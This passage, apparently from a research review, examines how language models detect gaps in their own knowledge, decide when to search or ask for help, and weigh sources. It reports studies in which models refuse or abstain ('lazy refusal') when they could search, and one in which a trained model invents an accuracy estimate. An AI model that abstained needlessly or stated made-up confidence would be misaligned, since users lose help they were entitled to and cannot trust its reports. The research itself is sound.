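Guessing among the ten places would give 10%. The scores are averages over six sets of labels, and they are somewhat inflated because the team kept the 300 concepts that models had located best in earlier trials. Llama was also unreliable with some labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an insertion.

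Two controls bear on the objection from Singh and colleagues. When Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself into the text at one of the ten places, without changing any activations, the models rarely picked that place. Random changes to the activations, of the same size, didn't lead them to the right place either. So these models respond to something more specific than an odd word or a large disturbance. But inserting one odd word is a much milder manipulation than claiming that the model is obsessed, and nobody has yet combined the two designs.

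Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count detecting a change in one's own activations as introspection, provided that the change causes the report internally and the report is not just the inserted concept showing up in the output. Singh and colleagues would reply that a simple rule could meet this standard. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would often be right. They think introspection requires a state that represents another state rather than merely responding to it. No experiment has met that requirement, and Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for it.

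### Thin and thick definitions

Part of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan defend a minimal definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state causes the description. The model's access to the state need not be direct, or better than anyone else's. They draw on interpretive accounts of human self-knowledge, such as Carruthers's.

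One of their examples concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a system picks its tokens. A model might write a sentence, notice that the sentence is rather wild and infer that its temperature is high. This could be introspection in the thin sense, because the temperature affected the sentence, which led to the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models can report their own temperature setting. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, while models asked for a factual sentence generally reported a low one. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well. They proposed a stricter definition, in which introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any method a third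 party could use with the same or less computation.

The thick definition excludes reports that anyone could make, but oddly, it can also change whether an assistant introspects when nothing inside the assistant has changed. Suppose an assistant checks its memory for Mike's number and correctly reports that it is missing. If somebody then builds an observer that predicts such failures equally well and uses little computation, the assistant no longer counts as introspecting. The thin definition avoids this problem but allows a model to learn about itself entirely by reading its own output, which Lindsey's criteria rule out. The most useful question for finding knowledge gaps, which lies between the two definitions, is whether the same internal condition causes both the failure and the report of it.

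Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, developed a way to test whether a model's reports of its preferences are based on its own states. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, might choose a washing machine using hidden random weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The training never included reports of the weights. Early on, the model chose well, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Further training on choices alone raised the correlation to 0.83.

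They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. In each pair, both models chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The team estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The overlap between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are identical. This suggests that accurate reports came partly from the same source as the choices. A similar comparison could show whether the components that lead an assistant to invent Mike's number also affect its answer to "do you know Mike's number?"

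### When an outside theory is good enough

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The studies support this conclusion. Evidence of privileged access is strongest for detecting insertions, which do not occur in ordinary use, and for predicting short replies after special training. For knowledge gaps, Ashuach and colleagues found a real but slight advantage.

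McCarthy's claim that a program needs beliefs about what it lacks can hold even if those beliefs don't come from introspection. The belief "I do not know Mike's number" is second-order whether the assistant tried and failed to recall the number or reasoned that models seldom know private numbers. Either way, it supports the conclusion that the assistant should look the number up. Reasoning from general rules may even be more accurate than introspection. For example, a rule that staff numbers change every few years would prompt the assistant to check an old number, while introspection can't detect that the number is outdated.

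A designer who wants to know when a model needs help with mathematics can therefore ask another capable model, or keep a record of past errors. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Hanqi Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found that predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as predictors designed for one model. On most factual questions, too, different models are right or wrong together.

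The source of the judgement matters when a model's knowledge differs from what an observer would expect. If a staff page with Mike's number happened to be in the assistant's training text, an assistant relying on a theory about models in general would search the directory for a number it already knows. If it could not recall a well-known helpline number that similar models recall correctly, it could confidently dial a wrong number. Further training creates the same problem, because a record of the model's old errors may no longer describe it. The self-predictions that Binder and colleagues studied, by contrast, changed along with the model's behaviour. In such cases the assistant needs some sign of whether its own recall has succeeded, and that sign must be available to the process that chooses between dialling and searching.

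## The case for trained habits, and tests of when models seek help

A developer who wants an assistant to look up Mike's number when it can't recall the number could hand-code this behavior, for example with a rule that starts a search whenever the assistant's confidence drops below 85%. The developer could instead reward the assistant for completed calls, so that it learns through training when a search helps. On the trained-habit view, this training is enough, and the assistant needs no belief about what it knows.

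### How reward could teach an assistant when to search

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and a training program scores each attempt and adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a completed call adds 1 point and a search subtracts 0.1. After thousands of calls, the assistant should tend to search before the kinds of call on which searching raised its score. The score depends only on completed calls and searches. The procedure requires only some difference between the calls where a search helps and the calls where it doesn't, such as an unfamiliar name, a foreign area code or weak recall.

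*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives this idea a theoretical basis. When an agent with a memory trains on many tasks from one family, its memory comes to represent what it has learned so far about the current task. Training turns the hard problem of calculating with probabilities into the easier one of fitting a curve to examples. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on prediction tasks and on gambling tasks where the agent must learn which option pays best. The trained agents behaved like agents that calculate the best choice from explicit probabilities. The two kinds of agent also had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

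An agent trained on many versions of the tiger problem should therefore learn to listen before opening a door, even if nobody gave it the value-of-information formula. This habit is far more flexible than a fixed reflex because it can depend on everything the agent has observed. But that dependence also brings the trained-habit view close to the decision theorist's. The agent's memory tracks the evidence about where the tiger is, so an observer would still ascribe first-order beliefs to it, though the criterion of economy gives no reason to ascribe beliefs about those beliefs as well.

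The theory covers the family of tasks used in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) says that in new situations, such agents act as if they knew exactly how uncertain things were. The paper changes the training to produce agents that behave differently when they lack knowledge of a situation. So reward can teach agents to be cautious in unfamiliar situations, but only if someone designs the training to do so.

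### Training a model to search only when it needs to

Rewarding a language model only for right answers, the most obvious choice, teaches it to search more than it needs to. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a model this way to answer questions with a search engine. By the 50th step of training it searched on nearly every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. This behavior was reasonable under that reward, because searches often helped and never lowered the model's reward, and information that carries no penalty has no negative value for an agent that uses it well.

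A fixed penalty for every search caused the opposite problem. The model skipped searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

SAAS charges only for searches that the model could have done without. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model first trains on right answers alone until its accuracy stops improving, so that it learns to use the search engine.
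2. It then attempts each question eight times, four times with search switched off and four times with it on.
3. The training program compares the two groups of attempts and labels the question.
4. The program subtracts 0.05 points from a correct attempt for each search that the label marks as needless, then adjusts the weights.
5. It repeats the comparison throughout training, because the model keeps changing.

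| Right answers without search | Right answers with search | Label | Searches that cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Any number | Search not needed | All of them |
| 0 | 1 to 4 | Search needed | Those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt |
| 1 | Any number | Undetermined | None |
| 0 | 0 | Undetermined | None |

If the model gets a question right in three of its four attempts without search, a correct answer after two searches scores 0.90 instead of 1. If it never succeeds without search, and its shortest successful attempt used two searches, a correct answer scores 1 after two searches and 0.90 after four. Searching doesn't lower the score of a wrong answer, so the model gains nothing by skipping searches it needs.

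Qwen2.5 7B averaged 2.94 searches per question when it was rewarded only for right answers, and 0.97 when it was trained with SAAS. Its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. With the simpler reward, the model searched on every question it could have answered from memory, compared with 45.9% of them under SAAS. Accuracy fell more on some questions that require several facts, from 57.6% to 53.6% on one set.

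The repeated comparison matters because the model's knowledge changes during training. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When Tang and colleagues instead fixed the labels before training, a smaller model reached 42.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% under the full method.

Each label is a claim about what the model knows, such as "this model can answer this question without help". The training program holds that information and never gives it to the model. This resembles the situated-automata approach, where a designer reasons about an agent's knowledge and then builds a machine that does no such reasoning. The finished model may contain only the effects of the labels. On a new question it might respond to the topic or to how well it is recalling the answer, and the published results don't show which. If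 the model later learned new facts, a habit tied to topics would go out of date, while a habit tied to recall could adjust.

Ignorance and searching are somewhat linked even before such training. Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Search2Skill* that four Qwen3 models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they later got wrong than on those they got right. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because hard questions look hard to any observer. But the models also stated which skill they thought they lacked, and a stronger model independently diagnosed the same failures. The two diagnoses matched often enough that supplying the missing skills would raise accuracy by an estimated 14.3 points on average. A model that names the skill it lacks comes closer to having a belief about a gap than one that only tends to search.

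### Three ways to get it wrong

An assistant can fail to notice that it lacks Mike's phone number and confidently dial an old one. It can notice the gap but reply "I don't know" when it could check a directory. Or it can check the directory when the search takes more effort than the call is worth. The first failure calls for more accurate confidence, the second for a stronger link between confidence and searching, and the third for weighing the effort of a search against its benefit.

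### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of whether models take account of the penalties for seeking help. A model sees a question with four options and can either answer it or consult an expert, whose answer replaces its own. A right answer from either source earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns 0. Consulting the expert incurs a fixed penalty plus a penalty for waiting, even if the expert is wrong. The prompt states the expert's accuracy and both penalties.

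The team gave seven open models 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of terms. The expert was right 60, 80 or 95% of the time, the fee was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the waiting charge took six values from 0 to 1.5 points. They measured each model's confidence in a separate prompt that did not mention an expert, and calibrated it. A model that wants the highest expected score should ask when

confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting charge.

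A model that is 70% confident in its own answer should ask a 95% accurate expert if the fee and the waiting charge are 0.1 each, because 0.70 is less than 0.95 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.75. If the waiting charge rises to 0.2, the value of asking falls to 0.65, and the model should answer for itself.

With a waiting charge of 1.5 points, a model that asks the expert scores −0.5 points or less even if the expert is right, while its own answer earns at least 0. All seven models still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. Asking scores lower however confident the model is, so this result does not depend on how well anyone measured confidence.

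All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, so the failure does not come from a complete inability to detect gaps in their knowledge. This fits what Kumaran and colleagues found for abstention. When waiting was free, the models asked on 38.3 to 97.9% of trials for the tenth of questions on which they were least confident, and on 0 to 52.0% for the most confident tenth.

However, they barely responded to the waiting charge or the expert's accuracy. Raising the charge from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced how often they asked by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.4. When consulting was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42.0 to 72.4 points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

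Some of the asking seems to be a reaction to wording. In a version with no deductions, adding a sentence saying that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking in five of the seven models, by as much as 23 points. The sentence gives a model no reason to ask more, but it may draw attention to the expert.

The mistake was common but not universal in a wider test of 46 models from nine developers. At the highest charge, the rate of asking was reliably above 5% in 28 models and above 50% in 16.

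### The missing calculation

You and colleagues also gave the seven models purely numerical tasks, to find which step of the comparison fails. The models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When the prompt gave their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5 to 69.0% of the time, on a test where always choosing the same action would score 50%. When the prompt gave both expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4 to 99.7% of the time. So they could compare the two scores but often failed to calculate them.

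Supplying the scores interferes with the main task, so it does not solve the problem. When three models answered science questions, adding a table with their confidence and the expected score for consulting lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points under the original wording.

These models had to choose immediately, with their reasoning mode switched off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found in *Act or Escalate?* that models do better when they can reason about costs in writing. Their models predicted outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the model should act only when its chance of being right is at least 75%.

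When they weren't told the costs, the eight models had very different thresholds. GPT-5 mini was as likely to act as to pass the case on when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5 nano when it was about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5 9B the costs or letting it reason first barely improved its choices, but doing both raised the share of correct choices from 62.0% to 78.8%. Telling GPT-5 mini the costs and having it reason more raised its share from 64.7% to 87.1%.

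DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the Qwen model on examples that wrote out the calculation, including the stated accuracy, the error rate and the expected cost of acting. The trained model almost always chose correctly, and it made no errors in a film-recommendation task it had not trained on. When the prompt left out the accuracy, the model still wrote out the calculation but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85%. Its choices were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48 to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a person's time.

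The contrast between habit and explicit reasoning is less clear here, because training gave the model a habit of reasoning explicitly, and that habit carried over to a new subject. But the calculation needed an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be right, and training on the calculation did not provide one. An assistant that always writes "my chance of being right is 80%" appears to state a second-order belief, but the estimate isn't useful because it is the same for every answer.

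### What training changed, and what an outside rule could do

You et al. also tried training, without written reasoning. They used three methods on three of their models and measured regret, the expected points a model loses by choosing the worse option. On new questions with terms like those used in training, regret fell by 59 to 87%.

The models also became less consistent. The team showed them groups of three offers with different accuracies and penalties but the same expected score for consulting. The share of groups in which a model varied its choice rose from 5–10% to 11–31%. The earlier consistency was only weak evidence that the models considered the terms, though, because a model that ignores them will also treat equivalent offers alike.

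As a control, the team trained one model, Qwen3 4B, on prompts with shuffled terms, so the stated costs no longer matched the choices that training rewarded. The model's choices hardly responded to the terms afterwards, yet regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the terms were correct. A large part of the improvement in regret can therefore come from a crude habit, a general change in how often a model asks, without any weighing of costs.

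The team also tried moving the decision to a separate program without changing the models. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or consulted Qwen3 32B, which was right about 64% of the time. The program compared each model's calibrated confidence with Qwen's accuracy, adjusted for penalties, and chose the stored answer with the higher expected score. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices did. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) similarly puts a layer around an unmodified agent to decide when the agent should get support.

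The team then replaced the model's confidence on each question with its average accuracy on earlier questions. Under this rule, a model either answers every question itself or consults on every question, depending on the terms. The gain was 0.185 to 0.276 points, at least as large as before. Confidence in individual questions had therefore added nothing, and the whole gain came from responding properly to the terms.

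This result supports those who doubt that a system must register each gap in its knowledge. A record of past performance was enough, and the designer could keep that record outside the model. But the test gave confidence in particular questions little chance to help. In 7 of the 18 sets of terms, the terms made one choice better at any level of confidence. The stated confidence may also have been a poor guide to particular questions. One model, Gemma 4 E4B, stated the same confidence for all of them.

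An assistant that can tell which questions it will get wrong can score higher by asking for help only on those. Suppose an assistant is right on 60% of questions and an expert is right on 80% of any group of questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, and asking the expert loses 0.1. Always answering earns 0.60 points per question, and always asking earns 0.70, so a designer who knows only these averages would have the assistant always ask. If the assistant asked on exactly the 40% of questions that it would get wrong, it would earn 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88. A real assistant's confidence will only partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so a designer has to measure whether using that confidence to decide when to ask earns more than always asking.

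A system that uses average accuracy also has a second-order belief, but it is very coarse and is stored in the outside program rather than in the model that answers the questions.

### Detecting a gap without acting on it

Commercial products come with their own search tools and training, most of it unpublished. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) audited five of these products, all older than the leading products of late 2026. They used 400 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "not enough information". Half were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training. The other half were textbook questions, which every model answered almost perfectly without searching.

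The audit could not tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched, and its count for Claude 3.5 Haiku was uncertain. The other three products gave these results when they could search:

| Product | Searched on textbook questions | Searched on news questions | Abstained on news questions without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 4% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 47% |

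GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched when they needed to and almost never otherwise. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those correctly. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times and answered correctly 42 times and wrongly 20 times.

In the 90 abstentions, Mistral Small seems to have detected a gap in its knowledge but not searched to fill it. It almost never abstained on textbook questions, so it doesn't simply abstain on everything. It abstained on 43% of the news questions when it had no search tool, so access to search didn't change its behaviour much. One explanation is that training taught the model to refuse when it detects signs of a gap, but not to search.

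The set-up may have contributed. The prompt told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts that it did not know, but because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. A second step also converted Mistral Small's text into one of the answer options without access to the question. With only one run per question, the audit is better evidence about these products in this set-up than about the models themselves.

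Reward can produce the same pattern. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that rewarding only right answers does not teach a search agent when to abstain. If developers also reward refusal, the agent tends to drift towards "lazy refusal", because refusing is much easier than running several searches. The paper therefore adjusts the reward for refusing based on an estimate of whether the model can answer the question, and lowers that reward when the model refuses too often.

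Evidence from activations also suggests that a model can contain information about a gap in its knowledge without using it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested six models on tasks without tools, then trained classifiers to predict failure from the activations just before each answer. The classifiers' discrimination scores were 0.89 to 0.96, although the models did not always call a tool when they needed one. Like the results from Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers, these scores do not show that the models themselves detect the gap.

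### Missing the gap

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast succeeded partly by responding to wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", compared with 1 of the 200 textbook questions. When a news question had such a cue, both models searched 98 to 99% of the time. Without one, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%. Mistral Small searched 34% of the time with a cue and 2% without.

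The word "recent" is a sensible reason to search, since a model's training ends at some date. But the word is part of the question, so a product that responds to it could be following a rule about the world rather than detecting that recall has failed. The two better products still searched on about four in five news questions without such time cues, so these cues cannot be the whole explanation. The questions may have contained other cues, such as unusually specific details. When these products did not search, they were usually right anyway. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 17 news questions and answered 11 of them correctly, so a skipped search is not always a failure to detect missing knowledge.

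An assistant that relies on such cues would probably search for "Mike's latest number" but dial from memory when the user just says "call Mike", even if Mike changed his number last week.

Models also miss gaps in their own abilities in mathematics. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models could solve each problem by having them attempt it 1,024 times without tools, then counted their tool calls when tools were available. Tool calls did not fall as reliability rose. Qwen3 8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made no call on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Training with a reward that balanced right answers against tool use cut calls by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, without reducing accuracy.

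Searching can make a model less likely to abstain when it should. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Some of these were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contained a false assumption, such as that tigers lay eggs, or left out something essential, such as whether "Georgia" meant the country or the American state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

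These searches could not help, because no search can find the winner of a match that hasn't been played. They also led some models to answer when they would otherwise have abstained, which hid a gap in the models' knowledge. The retrieved documents seem to be responsible. The six models examined for this abstained 89 to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16 to 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up just 13 to 22% of what the searches returned, because people rarely write that something is unknown.

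Xie and colleagues then compared several remedies, two of which bear directly on the dispute about habits. One showed the models a few examples of appropriate abstention, which is close to teaching a habit. The other made them judge whether a question had an answer before trying to answer it. On this task, the explicit judgement had no advantage over the examples. It raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 61.5%, and the examples raised it to 63.4%. Both lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

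### An experiment that could show a habit is enough

A model that searches well may have acquired second-order beliefs during training without anyone intending it, so good searching alone cannot show that a habit is enough without them. An experiment must also remove the surface cues, change the penalties and interfere with the model's internal states.

Researchers could teach a model about hundreds of pairs of invented people, giving it the job and telephone number of one person in each pair but only the job of the other. For example, it would learn Mike's job and number but only Lisa's job. Every name would then be familiar, and neither the wording nor the topic of a question would reveal which numbers the model had learned. Using unrelated questions and rewards like those in SAAS, the researchers would train one copy of the model to search. A second copy would learn to write down its chance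 of knowing the answer and compare the expected scores for answering and searching before choosing. The researchers would then ask both copies about the invented people, with penalties for searching and sources that neither copy had met in training.

The last step would be to find and remove the activations that drive the first copy's reply to "do you know Lisa's number?" This kind of intervention has partial precedents. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted sentences of doubt or confidence into models' reasoning and measured whether the models then called a tool. The models followed the inserted sentences without tracking their own competence, so the proposed test has to check *which* numbers a model looks up, not just how many.

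If the first copy looks up Lisa's number but not Mike's, adjusts to the new costs, and does as well as the second copy both before and after the removal, then a habit is enough for this task and the strict reading of McCarthy's claim is false. If the removal also ruins its searching, a single state probably guides both its reports and its searches, and that state would be a good candidate for a second-order belief. If the first copy searches well only at familiar costs while the second adapts to new ones, that would support the modest reading, because representing the gap in its knowledge would have helped the second copy.

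## Choosing a source: beliefs about what others know

An assistant that has found a gap in its knowledge must still decide whether to try Mary, a directory or the user. McCarthy's 1979 claim also covered programs that reason about where to get the knowledge they lack. His trip planner must ascribe knowledge to travel agents, airline reservation computers and, perhaps in a passive form, books. He expected such ascriptions to look more human as programs got better at interpreting what they are told. A program that can interpret only one data format must know how the source stores its information, but one that understands ordinary speech may need to know only that the travel agent knows the fare.

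### What the assistant believes about Mary

Suppose the assistant does not know Mike's number but believes that Mary does. Three beliefs are easy to confuse here:

1. Believe(assistant, Mike's number is 321-1234)
2. Believe(assistant, there is an *x* such that Know(Mary, Mike's number is *x*))
3. Believe(assistant, Know(Mary, there is an *x* such that Mike's number is *x*))

Belief 1 is first-order, and an assistant that holds it can dial Mike's number. Beliefs 2 and 3 are second-order and don't include the number. Only belief 2 is a reason to ask Mary, because belief 3 is just that she knows Mike has a number, which anyone who knows he has a telephone also knows.

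Konolige's *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System* (1980) illustrates the same distinction with a murder. The police want to interview someone who knows who murdered John, not everyone who has merely read in a newspaper that somebody did. Konolige wanted a planner that could cooperate with other agents, so he treated each agent's beliefs as a set of sentences and gave the planner a second language for describing those sets. This answers Moore's complaint that lists of beliefs handle ignorance badly. Even if the planner doesn't know Mike's number, it can state that Mary's set includes it. It can also state that a certain sentence does not follow from her set.

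As in Moore's theory, the *x* in belief 2 must be something like a string of digits, not just the phrase "Mike's telephone number".

The plan "ask Mary, then dial what she says" works like Moore's plan to read a safe's combination from a piece of paper and then dial it. For any number *x*, if Mary knows that Mike's number is *x* and answers honestly, the assistant will hear *x* and can dial it. This prediction depends on belief 2. An assistant with belief 1 doesn't need to ask, and an assistant with only belief 3 has no reason to expect Mary to give it a number.

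Konolige defined knowledge as true belief, so belief 2 includes a judgement that Mary is right about the number, whatever she thinks it is. An assistant that believed only that Mary had an opinion about the number could predict that it would learn her opinion, but not that calling the number she gave would reach Mike.

If Mary is to find the number in a drawer and make the call herself, the assistant must also predict what she will know after opening the drawer. Konolige thought the search for such plans would work much as it does in existing planners, but with harder reasoning at each step. He left building a practical planner to later work.

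### A table of past answers

The assistant could instead keep a table of how often each source has been right on each subject. Suppose Mary has given the right telephone number nine times out of ten but the right flight time twice out of six, and the directory has been right about 19 telephone numbers out of 20. The assistant can put these frequencies into the value-of-information formula, subtract the cost of consulting each source, and pick the source with the highest net value.

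Mary's entry in this table counts her answers, just as an entry for a thermometer would count its readings. Both are events in the world, so nothing in the table is about beliefs. The same kind of entry works for people, computers and books, so the designer does not need a notion of passive knowledge. If the table accounts for everything the assistant does, McCarthy's criterion of economy gives no reason to ascribe to the assistant beliefs about Mary's beliefs.

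An entry can also represent a role. Konolige noted that an agent can call the telephone operator without being able to tell one operator from another. A single entry for "the operator" is enough as long as the operators are about equally good.

### A new source

The table has no entry for Omar, who started work yesterday and shares an office with Mike. A defender of the table can reply that the assistant should group sources by type and use the record of people who share an office.

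Language models also tend to favour some types of source over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. They attributed each fact to an invented source, so the models had no track record by which to judge the source. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. The result shows which types of source the models presume to be more reliable, but a model could have these preferences without representing what any source believes.

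A related problem is how much a source's record on one subject should count toward trusting it on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models read about a fictional village where two people forecast the river level every week. According to a log, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models chose to consult the better forecaster in 96 to 100% of trials.

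The models also rated how likely claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Guan measured how much more the better forecaster's support raised a claim's rating than the other forecaster's support did. For new river forecasts, the difference was 15.5 to 41.1 points. For hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens were causing a summer fever, it was 18.2 to 30.3 points in five of the models and 3.3 in the sixth. For claims that spirits had caused the same events, it was at most 5.8 points.

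In another version, the better forecaster credited the correct forecasts to either a marked post in the water or messages from a river spirit. The log was the same in both cases, but citing the river spirit lowered the better forecaster's advantage on natural causes by about 5 to 18 points in all six models. The models' ratings therefore depended on how the forecaster claimed to get the information, as well as on the record of right and wrong answers.

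The table's defender could add a column for methods, which would be enough for Guan's results, since they concern reliability, and would also help with Omar. But a column recording whether Mike has told each person his number would help most. Konolige's planner had general rules of this kind, such as that anyone standing at an oven knows whether it is lit. With such a rule, the assistant can work out that Omar knows the number before he has answered any questions. If the assistant also uses the column to predict whom Omar can call and who still needs the number, the column functions as a belief about what other people know, and the criterion of economy would favour calling it one.

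### A source that may be mistaken or ignorant

Suppose Mike changed his number last Monday, while Mary was on leave, and told only Lisa. Mary's record on telephone numbers is still nine out of ten, and Lisa's is six out of ten. An assistant that relies on the table asks Mary, but one that keeps track of what Mary believes can predict that she will give the old number, so it asks Lisa. It can also warn Mary before she next tries to call Mike.

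To do this, the assistant must represent a belief that it takes to be false, without adopting the belief or replacing it with the truth. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested a basic form of this ability by giving 24 language models 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study, gives average results for older models and for those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o:

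| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly verified true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Correctly verified false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop for false beliefs of the user ("I believe that…") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop for false beliefs of someone else ("Mary believes that…") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows compare how well the models acknowledged true and false beliefs. When a user stated a false belief, models tended to correct it instead of acknowledging that the user held it.

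These results concern beliefs about others' beliefs. The small drop for "Mary believes that…" suggests that the newer models could represent a false belief, and that their trouble with users' false beliefs came from a tendency to correct them. That tendency could matter to the telephone assistant. If a user thinks Mike still has his old number, the assistant must register that belief to understand why the user's calls are failing. But the test was easy because each question stated the belief outright. The questions did not test whether a model could infer that Mary has the old number from the fact that she was on leave. The models are also well behind those of late 2026.

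An agent can sometimes work out an answer from a source's statement that it does not know. In a puzzle that Konolige formalised, a king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three wise men. He tells them that at least one dot is white and asks each in turn for the colour of his own. The first says that he does not know, so at least one of the other two dots must be white. The second, having heard this, also says that he does not know. If he saw a black dot on the third man, he would know that his own was white. The third man can therefore conclude that his own dot is white.

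The third man has learned the answer from two sources that did not have it, by reasoning about what the second man believed about the first man's knowledge. This reasoning works in the first round. If he had played many rounds, he could also use a table of past rounds, because two answers of "I don't know" always mean that the third dot is white.

A source may also withhold what it knows, as when a travel agent on commission does not mention a cheaper flight. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that people decide how far to trust advice by reasoning about the adviser's mind. An adviser's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether to trust their current advice if their motives have changed.

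### Sources that disagree

The table seems most useful when two sources contradict each other and the assistant knows nothing else about them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on such cases. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. In separate conversations, the models identified the observer with the better record and chose which report to accept. The team then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

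At face value, the records favour the better observer's report by seven to one. A model that relied on them would always accept that report, so the swap would change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. These are some of the results from the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
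| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models could tell which observer had the better record, but some of them hardly used this information. A study by You and colleagues similarly found that models barely responded to an expert's stated accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source's stated reliability also had little effect on GPT-5.4, while a Gemma model followed wrong hints far more often when the source was described as 90% reliable. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* that two small models moved towards a hint even when the prompt described its source as never right. Scale may not solve this problem, since the bigger and newer models in *Information Discernment in Large Language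 Models* (2026) were better at recognising truth but no better at using the reliability of sources. However, GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a model can make full use of a record.

Zhang and colleagues also gave three Qwen models what amounts to a table. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records was 1.0 point with the original text and 25.6 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts in prose. Arranging the same facts by source made almost no further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The smallest model did not respond to the records under any of these conditions. So even if a table contains all the necessary information, a model may need a rule for using it, and may fail to use it even with the rule.

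A table of individual records also leaves out whether sources are independent. Suppose Mike's number must end in 7 or 4, and that Mary, Lisa and Pat are each right 80% of the time. Mary and Lisa say 7, and Pat says 4. If all three learned the number separately, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of 7. If Lisa is only repeating what Mary told her, the odds are even. The three records are the same in both cases, so the assistant also needs to know where Lisa got her answer.

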